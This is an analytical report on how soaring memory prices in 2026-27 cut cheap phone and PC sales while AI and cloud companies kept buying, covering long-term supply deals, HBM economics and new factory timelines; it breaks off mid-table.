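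By autumn, phone makers seemed to expect lower sales. They were using up their stocks of storage chips and buying only enough to stay on good terms with suppliers, according to Evertiq. Omdia thought that high prices were discouraging consumers, and that retailers were restocking cautiously because each phone tied up more of their money. During China's Double 11 shopping festival in November, consumers bought 22 per cent fewer phones than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). This figure counts sales to consumers, not shipments to shops. If shops had only been running down their stocks, shipments would have fallen much further than sales.

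Demand destruction is harder to judge in PCs because PC makers kept buying memory aggressively even as high prices hurt notebook sales. They expected less memory to be available in 2027, so they probably ordered more than consumer demand justified, much as cloud companies over-ordered in 2018.

The cheapest phones don't fit either explanation well. Makers drop these models because they would lose money on them, so even customers who would have paid a little more can't buy them.

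### The cheapest phones and PCs

IDC expects shipments of phones costing less than $200 to fall by two-thirds between 2025 and 2027. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million of these phones. Subtracting them from IDC's totals gives shipments for the rest of the market.

| Price of phone | Shipped in 2025 (million) | Forecast for 2027 (million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 533 | 180 | −353 |
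| $200 or more | 734 | 773 | +39 |
| All phones | 1,267 | 953 | −314 |

Sales of phones costing $200 or more rise by 39 million, so phones under $200 account for more than the whole decline. At least 39 million sales must have moved up from the lower group, and probably more, since some people who used to buy expensive phones will also have put off a purchase. A sale can move up without the buyer choosing a better phone, for example when a $180 phone rises in price to $220.

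Memory makes up a much larger share of the cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one. IDC reported that by the middle of 2026, memory prices had risen almost 300 per cent in a year and memory made up over 65 per cent of the cost of parts in low-end phones. If memory quadrupled in price and the other parts' prices did not change, a share of 65 per cent would have been about 32 per cent a year earlier.

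If the price of memory quadruples, a $100 phone with $60 of parts, including $19 of memory, will need $76 of memory and $117 of parts in total, more than the phone used to sell for. The maker would have to raise the phone's price by 57 per cent to recover the extra $57. The parts for a $1,000 phone, which originally cost $450, including $54 of memory, would cost $162 more, but the maker could recover that by raising the price 16 per cent, or accept a smaller profit. The parts costs in this example are illustrative.

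Phone makers have been quickly abandoning the cheapest phones. According to Popal and colleagues, about 173 million phones shipped in 2025 cost less than $100, and shipments of such phones in the second quarter of 2026 were almost 60 per cent lower than a year earlier. Gartner expected buyers of basic phones to leave the market five times as fast as buyers of premium ones.

As smartphones costing less than $50 disappear, IDC thinks some people may go back to feature phones, which make calls and do little else. That would reverse years of progress in getting people online in poor countries. Many low-end makers plan to sell phones above $200 instead, but IDC sees too little demand at that price in emerging markets to replace the sales they are losing.

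Huawei instead kept its prices steady or reduced them, and sold entry-level phones running its own operating system, HarmonyOS. In August 2026 IDC expected shipments of HarmonyOS phones to nearly triple that year, to 51 million. IDC had found that the strategy worked especially well in China's smaller cities, where rival phones had become too expensive. Many people evidently still wanted a cheap phone. But Huawei took some of these sales from other brands, and some may reflect Huawei putting the new system on phones that used to run an older one.

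Cheap PCs are disappearing more slowly. Gartner expects PCs costing less than $500 to be gone by 2028. Gangwar reported that in December 2026 shops still offered some laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory below that price, and that IDC advised people to buy before the holiday season ended.

### Where phone sales fall most

Regions that buy many cheap phones lose the most sales. The forecasts in the table are from IDC in May 2026.

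| Region | Expected change in phone shipments, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Middle East and Africa | −23% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | −19% |
| Asia Pacific, except Japan and China | −14% |
| China | −13% |
| North America | −6.3% |

Phones costing less than $150 made up nearly 60 per cent of shipments in Africa in 2025, and nearly 30 per cent in India. In North America, 60 per cent of the phones shipped in early 2026 cost more than $800. Buyers in rich countries can also often pay in interest-free instalments, so a $200 price rise adds about $8 a month to a two-year plan. That is much easier to accept than paying $60 more at once for a phone that used to cost $100.

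Memory prices explain most of the steep fall in the Middle East and Africa, unless other changes happened to hide the effect of the war with Iran. The war may also have contributed by raising the cost of oil and transport, but *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) had already forecast a fall of 20.6 per cent there two days before the war began. By May the forecast was only 2.4 points lower.

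China's position has worsened since. According to 凤凰网, IDC forecast in December that China's phone shipments would fall by another 16.2 per cent in 2027, to 213 million. IDC forecast a smaller fall for the world as a whole.

### Why revenue grows while sales fall

The phone industry is taking in more money while selling fewer phones. IDC's December figures imply that phone revenue will grow by about 11 per cent in 2026, with prices up 28.7 per cent and shipments down 14 per cent (1.287 × 0.86 = 1.107). IDC forecast a further rise of 1.9 per cent in 2027, to $650 billion. Tom's Hardware's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages* reports an early IDC forecast that PC revenue would also grow in 2026, by 1.6 per cent to $274 billion.

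When demand is inelastic, a higher price brings in more revenue from the remaining buyers than it loses from those who leave. The lost buyers also spent much less than average. Assuming an average price of $130, the 353 million phones that drop out of the under-$200 group brought in about $46 billion, which was 8 per cent of phone revenue in 2025, although they made up 28 per cent of shipments.

The decline in cheap phones, those under $200, also raises the average price. IDC's percentages imply an average phone price of about $455 in 2025 and $682 in 2027. With cheap phones at $130, the others must have averaged about $690 in 2025. If both groups' prices stayed the same while cheap phones fell from 42 to 19 per cent of shipments, the overall average would still rise to about $585. On this calculation, more than half of the increase comes from the change in which phones people buy. The true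 share is smaller, because some phones leave the cheap group only when their makers raise the price past $200.

Higher revenue has not made phone makers richer, because so much of it goes to memory makers. TrendForce expected the average phone made in 2026 to have 8.5 gigabytes of DRAM, according to *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026). At Counterpoint's average price for the third quarter, that much DRAM costs about $129, up from about $29 a year earlier. The extra $100 would use up roughly three-quarters of the $130 increase in the average phone's price in 2026, even before the maker pays more for storage. This is only a rough estimate, since phone memory does not cost exactly the average, but Samsung's results are consistent with it. The company made a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, while its phone and network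 division made a loss.

### Which purchases may come back

IDC expects only a small recovery in 2028, with phone shipments growing by 3.1 per cent and PC shipments by 4 per cent, which would leave both well below their 2025 levels. Over the previous two years, makers would have sold about 490 million fewer phones and 110 million fewer PCs than if sales had stayed at the 2025 level. But most of the extra memory will not arrive until the second half of 2028, and AI companies will get much of it. The forecast therefore shows how long prices will keep buyers away, but not how many would return if memory became cheap.

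Delayed replacement probably explains most of the lost PC sales. Gartner expected businesses to keep their PCs 15 per cent longer by the end of 2026, and consumers 20 per cent longer. If lifetimes settled at those levels, annual sales to existing owners would be 13 per cent lower for businesses and 17 per cent lower for consumers. That is enough to explain the entire fall in shipments Gartner forecast for 2026, even if nobody gave up owning a PC.

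Few of these owners can be waiting for lower prices, though, because IDC expects every major phone brand to raise prices by 10 to 30 per cent in 2027 and does not expect average prices to return to their 2025 level. Owners who believe this forecast will still replace devices that wear out or lose security updates, but manufacturers will not recover many of the sales they miss in the meantime.

Makers have also been fitting less memory in each device. Phone makers settled on 12 gigabytes of DRAM for expensive models, 8 for mid-range ones and often 4 for the cheapest. IDC expected some new phones to have two-thirds as much DRAM and half as much storage as similar phones a year before. PC makers put smaller solid-state drives in mainstream models.

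Gartner expected memory to rise from 16 per cent of the cost of a PC's parts to a peak of 23 per cent. If PCs had kept the same amount of memory and storage, a 130 per cent price rise would have raised that share to about 30 per cent. The lower forecast is consistent with a cut of about a third in the memory and storage in each PC, although contracts that delayed the price rise, or higher prices for other parts, would also lower the share.

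Averages hide some of these cuts. Suppose four phones in a market of ten have 4 gigabytes of memory and six have 12, for an average of 8.8. If two of the small ones disappear and makers cut the large ones to 10, the average is still 8.5, but the total has dropped from 88 gigabytes to 68. Most of the missing memory is the 12 gigabytes cut from the large phones, which will never be restored because owners cannot add memory to a phone. Owners of many desktop PCs and some laptops can add memory when prices fall.

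Other buyers have turned to used phones, which IDC says are becoming more popular. As with graphics cards, the buyer gets a phone but the maker loses a sale. Used phones can't replace cheap new ones indefinitely, because they come from people who upgrade, and those people are now keeping their phones longer.

Sales of phones costing less than $100 are the most likely to be lost permanently. Popal and Jeronimo call this segment "permanently uneconomical" because they expect memory prices to stay above their earlier level. If all 173 million of these phones disappeared and none of their buyers moved to a more expensive model, the loss would account for 55 per cent of the gap between 2025 and 2027.

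Even so, it is too early to call this loss permanent while memory is still expensive. People in Lagos or Lucknow who cannot afford a $150 phone may want an $80 one as much as they did in 2025. If memory became cheap enough again, how far sales recovered would depend on whether any manufacturer still made $80 phones and how many former buyers had already got used ones.

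## Why AI companies have kept buying memory

Phone and PC makers lost out to AI companies, which kept buying memory as its price rose sharply. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), contract prices for server DRAM rose by 64 per cent in the second half of 2025 and would rise by about a further 270 per cent in 2026. Together, those increases would multiply the price by about six. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) still put growth in server shipments in 2026 at 17 per cent.

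AI companies may still be sensitive to price even though they have kept buying memory. They now want more memory at any given price than they did before, and nobody can observe how much they would have bought if prices hadn't risen. Several reasons could explain why they have cut back so little, and some will weaken as memory gets more expensive.

### What a server earns

Companies buy servers for the income they expect from them. Suppose a server costs $300,000, including $40,000 of memory, and its owner expects it to earn $150,000 a year, after running costs, for four years, or $600,000 in all. If memory becomes five times as expensive, the server costs $460,000 and is still worth buying. Ignoring interest, the server would pay for itself unless memory became more than 8.5 times as expensive.

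This kind of demand barely responds to price up to a point, but beyond that it can collapse. If a buyer came to expect only $110,000 a year from the $460,000 server, it would earn $440,000 over four years, which is less than its price. Disappointing revenue could therefore stop companies from buying, even though a fivefold price rise did not.

So far, revenue has grown quickly. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to about 47 per cent, from about 144 per cent in the second quarter.

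IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) argues that AI demand compounds because each new use builds on earlier ones. That may be true of AI use, but orders for memory can fall even while use is growing, as they did when cloud companies paused buying in 2018.

### Rivalry and early buying

TechSpot reports that some AI companies have bought chips before they had the electricity or buildings to use them. Rivalry between the companies might explain this better than expected revenue alone, since idle chips bring in no revenue.

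Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year. Expanding costs $3 billion, and a company that expands alone takes $4 billion from its rival. Each does better by expanding, whatever the other does, because it either gains $4 billion or avoids losing it. Both therefore expand, and each earns $7 billion, although each would have kept $10 billion if neither had expanded. Higher memory prices stop them from expanding only when they push the cost above $4 billion.

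The evidence that rivalry drives the buying is indirect, because companies that feared running short would also buy early, as they did when they placed duplicate orders in earlier shortages. When some Chinese cloud companies reduced their orders of server DRAM for 2027, North American ones quickly took the memory, according to *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026). This shows that the North American companies wanted more memory than they had been able to get, whatever their motive.

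### Memory that keeps processors busy

A phone still works with less memory, but an AI server with less memory may waste its processors, which are its most expensive part. The server's memory has to hold the model and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every conversation in progress. Without the cache, the processors would have to repeat much of their work for each new word. A server that is short of memory can handle fewer conversations at once, so its processors sit idle more of the time.

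EE Times' *Who Breaks First in the Memory Supercycle?* (2026) argues that this makes AI demand inelastic even when memory is 40 to 50 per cent of the cost of a system's parts. A typical AI system in 2026 has between 192 and 288 gigabytes of HBM, plus ordinary DRAM and 20 to 30 terabytes of flash storage. The article describes makers of industrial equipment, cars and telecoms equipment as moderately sensitive to price. They can fit less memory or delay a product, but have to test each change at length.

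Cutting memory is more worthwhile when memory makes up more of a system's cost. Removing a quarter of the memory saves about 4 per cent of the system's cost if memory is 15 per cent of it, 12 per cent if memory is 47 per cent, and 17 per cent if memory is 68 per cent. The owner gains if output falls by a smaller percentage than cost. EE Times' argument is therefore strong at early 2025 prices, but weakens as memory's share of the cost rises.

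### Where the money comes from

Large cloud companies have been able to pay because they have other profitable businesses and can borrow cheaply. In May 2026 DRAMeXchange expected the nine largest to increase their capital spending by 79 per cent that year, which would bring it to 34 per cent of their revenue. By August TrendForce expected the major cloud companies' spending to grow by 98 per cent in 2026 and by another 50 per cent in 2027.

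If revenue grew by 20 per cent in 2027 and capital spending by 50 per cent, capital spending would rise from 34 per cent of revenue to more than 42 per cent. In July TrendForce noted that some cloud companies already had negative free cash flow, meaning that they invested more cash than their businesses generated. It called the effect of memory prices on their investment plans a key variable to watch.

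Smaller companies that rent out AI processors, known as neoclouds, have fewer financial resources. Kim Yong-kwan, a president in Samsung's chip division, said in November that their funding problems were unlikely to threaten the AI industry's growth because they make up only about 8 per cent of the market (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*). Samsung sells memory to AI companies, so Kim has a reason to be reassuring. The same month, Elon Musk warned that delays in opening data centres could leave the industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital, because companies would have paid for equipment that was not yet earning money.

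### Five-year agreements

Long-term agreements covered 20 to 30 per cent of the memory industry's business from 2023 to 2025 and generally more than half by 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *详解存储长协* (2026), which draws on a Goldman Sachs comparison. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that the new agreements with AI and cloud companies last three to five years. IDC estimates that AI customers have secured about half of memory production capacity, but this figure also includes ordinary orders.

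Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, described the older agreements as twelve-month handshake deals that could not force customers to buy, according to 박 (2026), in *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*. Most of Micron's new agreements run until the end of 2030 and are "take-or-pay", so customers have to pay for the agreed amount even if they don't take it, and the contracts give them no way out.

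The table combines these accounts with the comparison of the three big DRAM makers in 박 (2026), *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*.

| Maker | Length | Price | Customers' commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Five years, extended by a year every year | Floor for standard products; falls limited to 5% a quarter, rises unlimited | Prepayments, about a quarter of them received by August |
| SK hynix | Usually five years | Varies by customer; no ceiling, according to 华尔街见闻 | Deposits that vary by customer |
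| Micron | Mostly to the end of 2030; three years for some, such as carmakers | Mostly a floor and a ceiling; some follow the market | Take-or-pay; $22 billion in prepayments and financial commitments, $18 billion of it cash |
| Sandisk | Up to five years, averaging more than four | Floor | Financial guarantees of more than $11 billion |

Samsung plans to put 60 to 70 per cent of its DRAM and NAND flash capacity under such agreements. It has signed with five large data-centre companies, and by August was close to signing with five AI customers. SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM output is practically sold out until 2029, counting agreements it is still negotiating.

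The sums are large even at the lowest prices the agreements allow. In June, *Micron inks long-term supply agreements worth $100 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported the total for Micron. The $100 billion is the minimum value of 14 of Micron's 16 agreements, and works out at about $22 billion a year until the end of 2030. Sandisk's eight agreements guarantee it at least $93.9 billion, or about $20 billion a year, nearly half its current revenue. Mehrotra said that even at the price floor, Micron's gross margin would be well above its peak in any earlier cycle.

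Once a company has signed a purchase contract, a higher market price gives it little reason to buy less. Suppose it has agreed to take 100 units for at least $60 each but turns out to need only 80. It owes at least $6,000 either way, so it may as well take all 100 and store the extra 20. Hard drive buyers ended up with too much stock in 2012 partly for this reason.

Companies with agreements also concentrate any cutbacks on the memory that the agreements don't cover. If 60 per cent of a company's purchases are under agreement and its needs fall by 12 per cent, it has to cut its other purchases by 30 per cent. Chinese cloud companies did this in late 2026, when they reduced their orders of server DRAM outside their agreements but not the agreed amounts.

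AI companies signed many of the agreements after prices had soared, so the agreements can't explain why the companies first wanted so much memory. But they will keep some companies buying after the original reasons have weakened, for as long as those companies can pay.

### Memory's share of capital spending

TrendForce estimates that DRAM and NAND flash will take 47 per cent of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. J.P. Morgan expects 52 and 73 per cent for the same years, according to pequityresearch's *The Memory Feedback Loop*. The investor Gavin Baker expects DRAM alone to take 30 to 40 per cent in 2027, according to TechNews' *SpaceX 投資明星：DRAM 將狂吸資料中心 3-4 成支出* (2026). Such figures are uncertain, partly because cloud companies buy most of their HBM inside processors from Nvidia and others, so analysts have to decide how much of a processor's price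 to count as memory.

With a fixed budget, a higher memory price must reduce the quantity of something. Suppose a company has a budget of *B* dollars, and each server needs *m* units of memory at a price of *P*, plus other parts that cost *c* dollars. The number of servers it can buy is:

B / (c + mP)

For small changes in price, the elasticity of the company's demand for memory is then minus memory's share of the cost of a server. If memory is 10 per cent of the cost, the elasticity is −0.1, the figure assumed for AI companies in the earlier two-group market. With TrendForce's figures for memory's share, the elasticity is −0.47 in 2026 and −0.68 in 2027. Forecasts imply that consumers respond about as strongly to the prices of phones and PCs. A 20 per cent rise in the price of memory would cut the number of servers the company buys by 9 per cent at the 2026 share and 12 per cent at the 2027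 share.

AI companies have so far kept buying memory by raising their budgets. The table applies TrendForce's shares and growth rates to a budget of 100 in 2025.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

On these figures, cloud companies would increase their spending by half in 2027 and still have 9 per cent less for processors, buildings and power equipment. TrendForce expects the supply of server memory to grow by 27 per cent, but the companies would probably struggle to use that much more memory while spending less on the machines that go with it. TrendForce expects them either to raise their budgets further or to put less memory in each system.

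The 68 per cent may be too high, though. In November TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419 billion for NAND flash, which are 69 and 29 per cent more than in 2026, or 56 per cent more combined. If the major cloud companies' memory spending grew at that combined rate, memory would take 49 per cent of their budgets in 2027, and they could spend about 45 per cent more on everything else. Their memory spending will probably grow faster than the market, because memory makers are moving capacity to servers. Spending on everything else would shrink if memory's share passed about 65 per cent.

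### Signs of retreat since mid-2026

Chinese cloud companies have cut back the most. In the last quarter of 2026 they sharply reduced their orders of solid-state drives for 2027. The reduction was larger than the increase in orders from North American companies. TrendForce then lowered its forecast for the rise in NAND flash contract prices that quarter from 15–20 per cent to 8–13 per cent, and predicted a fall of up to 5 per cent in early 2027. According to 권, the Chinese companies had trouble getting AI processors, already held large stocks, and were slow to make money from AI. None of these reasons is a direct response to the price of memory, and the first is another case of joint demand.

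In North America, buyers are cutting back mostly through the design of servers. TrendForce found in May that businesses were moving towards server memory modules of low or medium capacity. The reasons it gave included cost and shortages of processors and of the largest modules. 龙, in *AI存储税”！Trendforce称：2027年，存储将占主要云厂资本开支的68%*, cites an August TrendForce report that Nvidia was considering less HBM for Rubin Ultra, a future AI processor. Less memory per processor need not mean less memory in total, and the same is true of the shorter memory stacks that some SK hynix customers reportedly wanted.

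Cloud companies are also trying to use their memory more efficiently. TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* (2026) predicts that they will turn to tiering, which moves less-used data to cheaper and slower memory, and to pooling, which lets several servers share memory. Suppose ten servers usually need 600 gigabytes each but occasionally need 1,000. Without pooling, they need 10,000 gigabytes in total. If no more than three need 1,000 at the same time, they can share 7,200.

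Software can reduce the need for memory too. Nvidia's KVTC and Google's TurboQuant compress the KV cache, according to TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026). Suppose a server has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and the model takes 400. If each conversation's cache takes 2 gigabytes, the server can handle 300 conversations. If compression halves the cache, the same server can handle 600, or the owner can buy a server with 700 gigabytes and still handle 300. Only a company that already has enough capacity will buy the smaller server. A company with customers waiting will buy as much memory as before and use it to handle more conversations.

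These savings have not yet outweighed the growth in servers' memory needs. TrendForce expects memory per server to rise in 2027, partly because each AI server will have more HBM.

Delayed data centres are harder to interpret, because a company may postpone a building for lack of electricity rather than because of memory prices, and it may keep its place in the queue for chips. Shortages of other equipment had also been holding memory demand down. When the supply of server processors improved in the last quarter of 2026, cloud companies ordered more DRAM to go with them, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026).

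AI companies could also pass the shortage on to their users by charging more or limiting use. People would then use AI less than they wanted to. This would be demand destruction among AI customers, but memory orders would not fall, because the servers would still be busy. Falling rental prices for AI processors would be a better warning that memory orders might fall, since they would mean that owners had more machines than they had work for.

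Anthropic's results suggest that by the third quarter of 2026 this had not happened. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit the quarter before, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune. Anthropic chose to rent computing power at high prices rather than go without it, so its demand was still inelastic. The operating loss was about 3 per cent of revenue, and the net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge. But a company whose computing costs exceed its revenue can't keep paying any price unless investors cover the difference. Memory is also only one of many costs in a rental price, so the loss doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a rise in memory prices alone.

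### How much memory phones and PCs free

When people buy fewer phones and PCs, memory makers can sell that memory to other buyers. How much memory this frees depends on the share of DRAM that each use takes, and estimates differ. TrendForce puts HBM and the main type of server module at 51 per cent of DRAM supply in 2026, measured in bits. *Forecast* (Pant, 2026), a summary Gartner published in March, puts servers at 38 per cent.

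Neither source gives a share for phones and PCs, so the calculation below assumes that together they take 40 per cent if servers take 51 per cent, and 50 per cent if servers take 38 per cent. Cars, televisions and other products use the rest. At 8.5 gigabytes per phone and an assumed 16 per PC, phones use about 70 per cent of the combined memory in phones and PCs. IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 12.6 per cent in 2027 and PC shipments by 11.2 per cent, and TrendForce expects server memory supply to grow by 27 per cent. In the table, total DRAM supply in 2026 is 100 units.

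| Assumptions | Freed by phones and PCs in 2027 | Growth in server memory | Share of growth covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce's server share | 4.9 | 13.8 | 35% |
| The same, but missing phones had only 4 gigabytes | 3.0 | 13.8 | 22% |
| Gartner's server share | 6.1 | 10.3 | 59% |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first, because most of the phones that disappear are cheap ones with little memory. Makers can free more memory by putting less in the phones they still make. IDC's forecast implies 773 million phones priced above $200 in 2027. Taking one gigabyte out of each would free more memory than losing 137 million phones with 4 gigabytes each.

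Factory capacity freed by making less phone memory doesn't always produce an equal amount of server memory. If HBM needs three times as much capacity per bit as phone memory, giving up 3 gigabytes of phone memory yields only 1 gigabyte of HBM.

In every row, server memory grows by more than the amount that phones and PCs free up. The 27 per cent is growth in supply, and TrendForce expects demand to grow faster, so the shortage would get worse in 2027 even after AI companies had absorbed all the memory that consumers gave up.

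The shortage would be much worse, however, if consumers had not cut back. TrendForce estimated in July that DRAM supply would fall short of demand by 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. Phone and PC shipments fell that year by about as much as IDC expects them to fall in 2027, so the decline probably freed more memory than the remaining shortfall. In March, Pant had estimated a shortfall of 6.3 per cent and expected phone and PC demand for memory, measured in gigabytes, to fall by 7 per cent. The two firms may define a shortfall differently, so the difference between their estimates can't be attributed to consumers alone.

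### Absorbed by AI or slowing the price rise

Events in late 2026 support the view that AI companies are buying the memory that consumers no longer buy. Phone makers needed less DRAM in the fourth quarter, but 蘇 reports that their allocations remained tight because memory makers kept moving capacity to servers. PC makers might have less DRAM to buy in 2027 for the same reason.

Weaker consumer demand also appears to be slowing price rises. TrendForce cited lower demand for consumer products as one reason DRAM prices would rise more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐* (2026). In November, TrendForce forecast that quarterly increases would keep shrinking, from 5–10 per cent in early 2027 to 0–5 per cent in each of the last two quarters of that year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*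 (2026). Spot prices for two common types of DRAM fell by just under 1 per cent in late November.

Slower price rises don't prove that memory is easier to get, because price ceilings in long-term agreements also limit increases. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that makers were restricting shipments and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters. This forecast probably refers to the supply left for customers without long-term agreements, since TrendForce expects the makers' total output to grow.

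Both views can be right, since one is about where the memory goes and the other is about how fast its price rises. Even small price increases would leave DRAM expensive. If prices followed the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly forecasts, conventional DRAM would cost about 45 per cent more on average in 2027 than in 2026, because prices were still low at the start of 2026.

Consumers have had more effect on the market for NAND flash than on the market for DRAM. Phones and notebooks still account for nearly 40 per cent of NAND demand, about as much as servers. TrendForce estimated that NAND supply would fall 4 to 5 per cent short of demand in 2026, but it expects prices to fall in 2027 because of weak consumer demand, the Chinese order cuts and growing output. Servers take a larger share of DRAM, and North American companies have replaced the DRAM buyers who left.

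## How memory makers responded and when new supply arrives

Memory makers entered the shortage with too few factories because they had just come through a glut. Phone and PC sales fell after the pandemic, and in 2023 Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all lost money on memory and cut output and investment. ICTbusiness' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026* attributes part of the supply gap to this long period of under-investment.

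By 2026 memory makers had plenty of money. In August, Gartner (2026) expected worldwide memory revenue to rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026. But makers lacked clean rooms, the dust-free halls where they process wafers.

### How long it takes to add output

The table shows four ways a maker can get more of a scarce type of memory. The times for the first two are rough industry norms.

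| Method | Time to first output | Effect on total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a line to another product | About three months, or more than six for HBM | None, or a fall if the new product is HBM |
| Convert a line to a denser process | About a year | Up to 30% more from each converted wafer |
| Equip an existing building | One and a half to two years | Adds wafers |
| Build on a new site | Three to five years | Adds wafers |

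Memory makers can quickly switch production between DRAM for phones, PCs and servers because all three need much the same equipment. They relied on this heavily in 2025 and 2026. Switching to HBM takes longer because the maker also has to connect, stack and test the finished chips.

Micron said in February 2025 that its newest and densest process, 1-gamma, produced over 30 per cent more bits per wafer than the one before. A maker that moved half its wafers to such a process would raise its output by 15 per cent without a new building. But engineers have to stop a line to replace its machines, so output can dip first. Denser processes also involve more steps and so need more floor space per wafer.

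Memory makers can add supply much sooner by buying an existing factory than by building a new one. In January 2026 Micron agreed to buy a factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chip maker Powerchip, and expected it to produce substantial amounts of DRAM from the second half of 2027. Micron announced its new factory in Boise, Idaho, in September 2022, and in December 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027, nearly five years after the announcement. Deloitte says building a memory factory and scaling up production usually takes three to five years.

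Several memory makers plan to open new capacity in 2027, but construction, equipment and raw materials will delay any meaningful increase until the second half of the year, according to a TrendForce release carried by Tirto. Since chips take months to make, TrendForce does not expect much extra output until 2028.

### Why more HBM means fewer bits

Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation it was then making, needed about three times as many wafers as ordinary server and PC memory to produce the same number of bits. It expected the ratio to be higher for the next generation, HBM4. HBM chips are larger for the same number of bits, partly because they need room for the vertical connections, and one faulty chip can spoil a whole stack.

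Suppose a wafer yields one unit of bits as ordinary DRAM and a third of a unit as HBM.

| Wafers | Share used for HBM | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 20% | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 |
| 100 | 30% | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 110 | 30% | 77 | 11 | 88 |

A maker that moves from the second row of the table to the last row processes 10 per cent more wafers but produces only 1.5 per cent more bits, and its output of ordinary DRAM falls by almost 4 per cent. TrendForce (2026) noted in May 2026 that HBM was reducing the capacity left for ordinary DRAM, and that this strengthened makers' position in price negotiations.

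By late 2026, ordinary DRAM had probably become a more profitable use of a wafer than HBM. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes. The common 16-gigabit DRAM chip sold for $48 in September, or $3 per gigabit. If a gigabit of HBM takes up three times as much wafer area as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM, a wafer would bring in between $1 and $1.83 as HBM for every $3 it would bring in as ordinary DRAM, before subtracting the extra cost of stacking. Micron's managers confirmed that HBM had the lower profit margin, though they said higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap, 华尔街见闻 reported.

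Makers could therefore raise both their profits and the world's supply of bits by moving wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM. In the example, cutting HBM's share of wafers from 30 per cent to 20 per cent would add about 8 per cent to total bits. Makers have limited freedom to do this, because customers have already signed up for most of Micron's HBM for 2027, and Micron expects demand for HBM to grow faster than demand for other DRAM until 2028.

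### What each maker is building

The dates below come from the makers' own announcements between November 2025 and January 2026.

| Maker | Project | Planned timing |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | M15X in Cheongju, mainly for HBM | First wafers in February 2026 |
| SK hynix | First factory in Yongin | Opens in February 2027 |
| Micron | First new factory in Boise | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan | Substantial output from the second half of 2027 |
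| Micron | Second new factory in Boise | In operation by the end of 2028 |
| Micron | New York | Output from about 2030 |
| Samsung | P5 in Pyeongtaek | Begins operating in 2028 |
| CXMT | Upgrades to production lines | No date for extra output |

In October 2026, Counterpoint analyst Kang Kyung-soo still expected much the same sequence, with new output from SK hynix and Micron starting in 2027 and from Samsung and CXMT in 2028 (황, 2026, *2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*).

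Much of the new output already has a buyer. By the end of September 2026, customers had committed to more than 75 per cent of Micron's 2027 production, and Micron was negotiating mostly about 2028. Its data-centre revenue had quadrupled in a year. Samsung and SK hynix have also promised large parts of their capacity to AI companies under long-term agreements.

Rich phone makers can reserve memory too. In November, EconoTimes carried a South Korean newspaper report that Apple was close to a multi-year agreement with Samsung, starting in 2027. Makers of cheap phones have less to offer suppliers. According to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), some of their memory will have to come from the Taiwanese suppliers Nanya and Winbond, and Winbond is also filling the gap in consumer DRAM.

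CXMT could matter more to them. In its December 2025 share prospectus, the company planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion), spending 20.5 billion on upgrading its production lines and DRAM technology and the rest on research. It sells to the phone makers Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo, but also to Chinese cloud companies, which may outbid the phone makers. In June 2026, IDC expected technology restrictions to keep limiting which manufacturing processes Chinese makers can use.

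### The value of waiting

A company that builds a memory factory can't get most of its money back if demand is lower than expected. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue that a company in this position should not build merely because the expected profit is positive. If it builds now, it gives up the chance to wait and learn more, and that chance is worth money.

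Suppose a memory maker is considering a factory that costs $20 billion, of which $5 billion is for the building and $15 billion is for equipment. The factory's output will be worth $40 billion if demand stays strong and $8 billion if demand weakens, and the two are equally likely. The maker will know in a year whether demand is strong or weak, but if it waits until then to start, it loses $6 billion of early profit when demand is strong. The table shows the maker's gain or loss in billions of dollars, ignoring interest.

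| Decision | Strong demand | Weak demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
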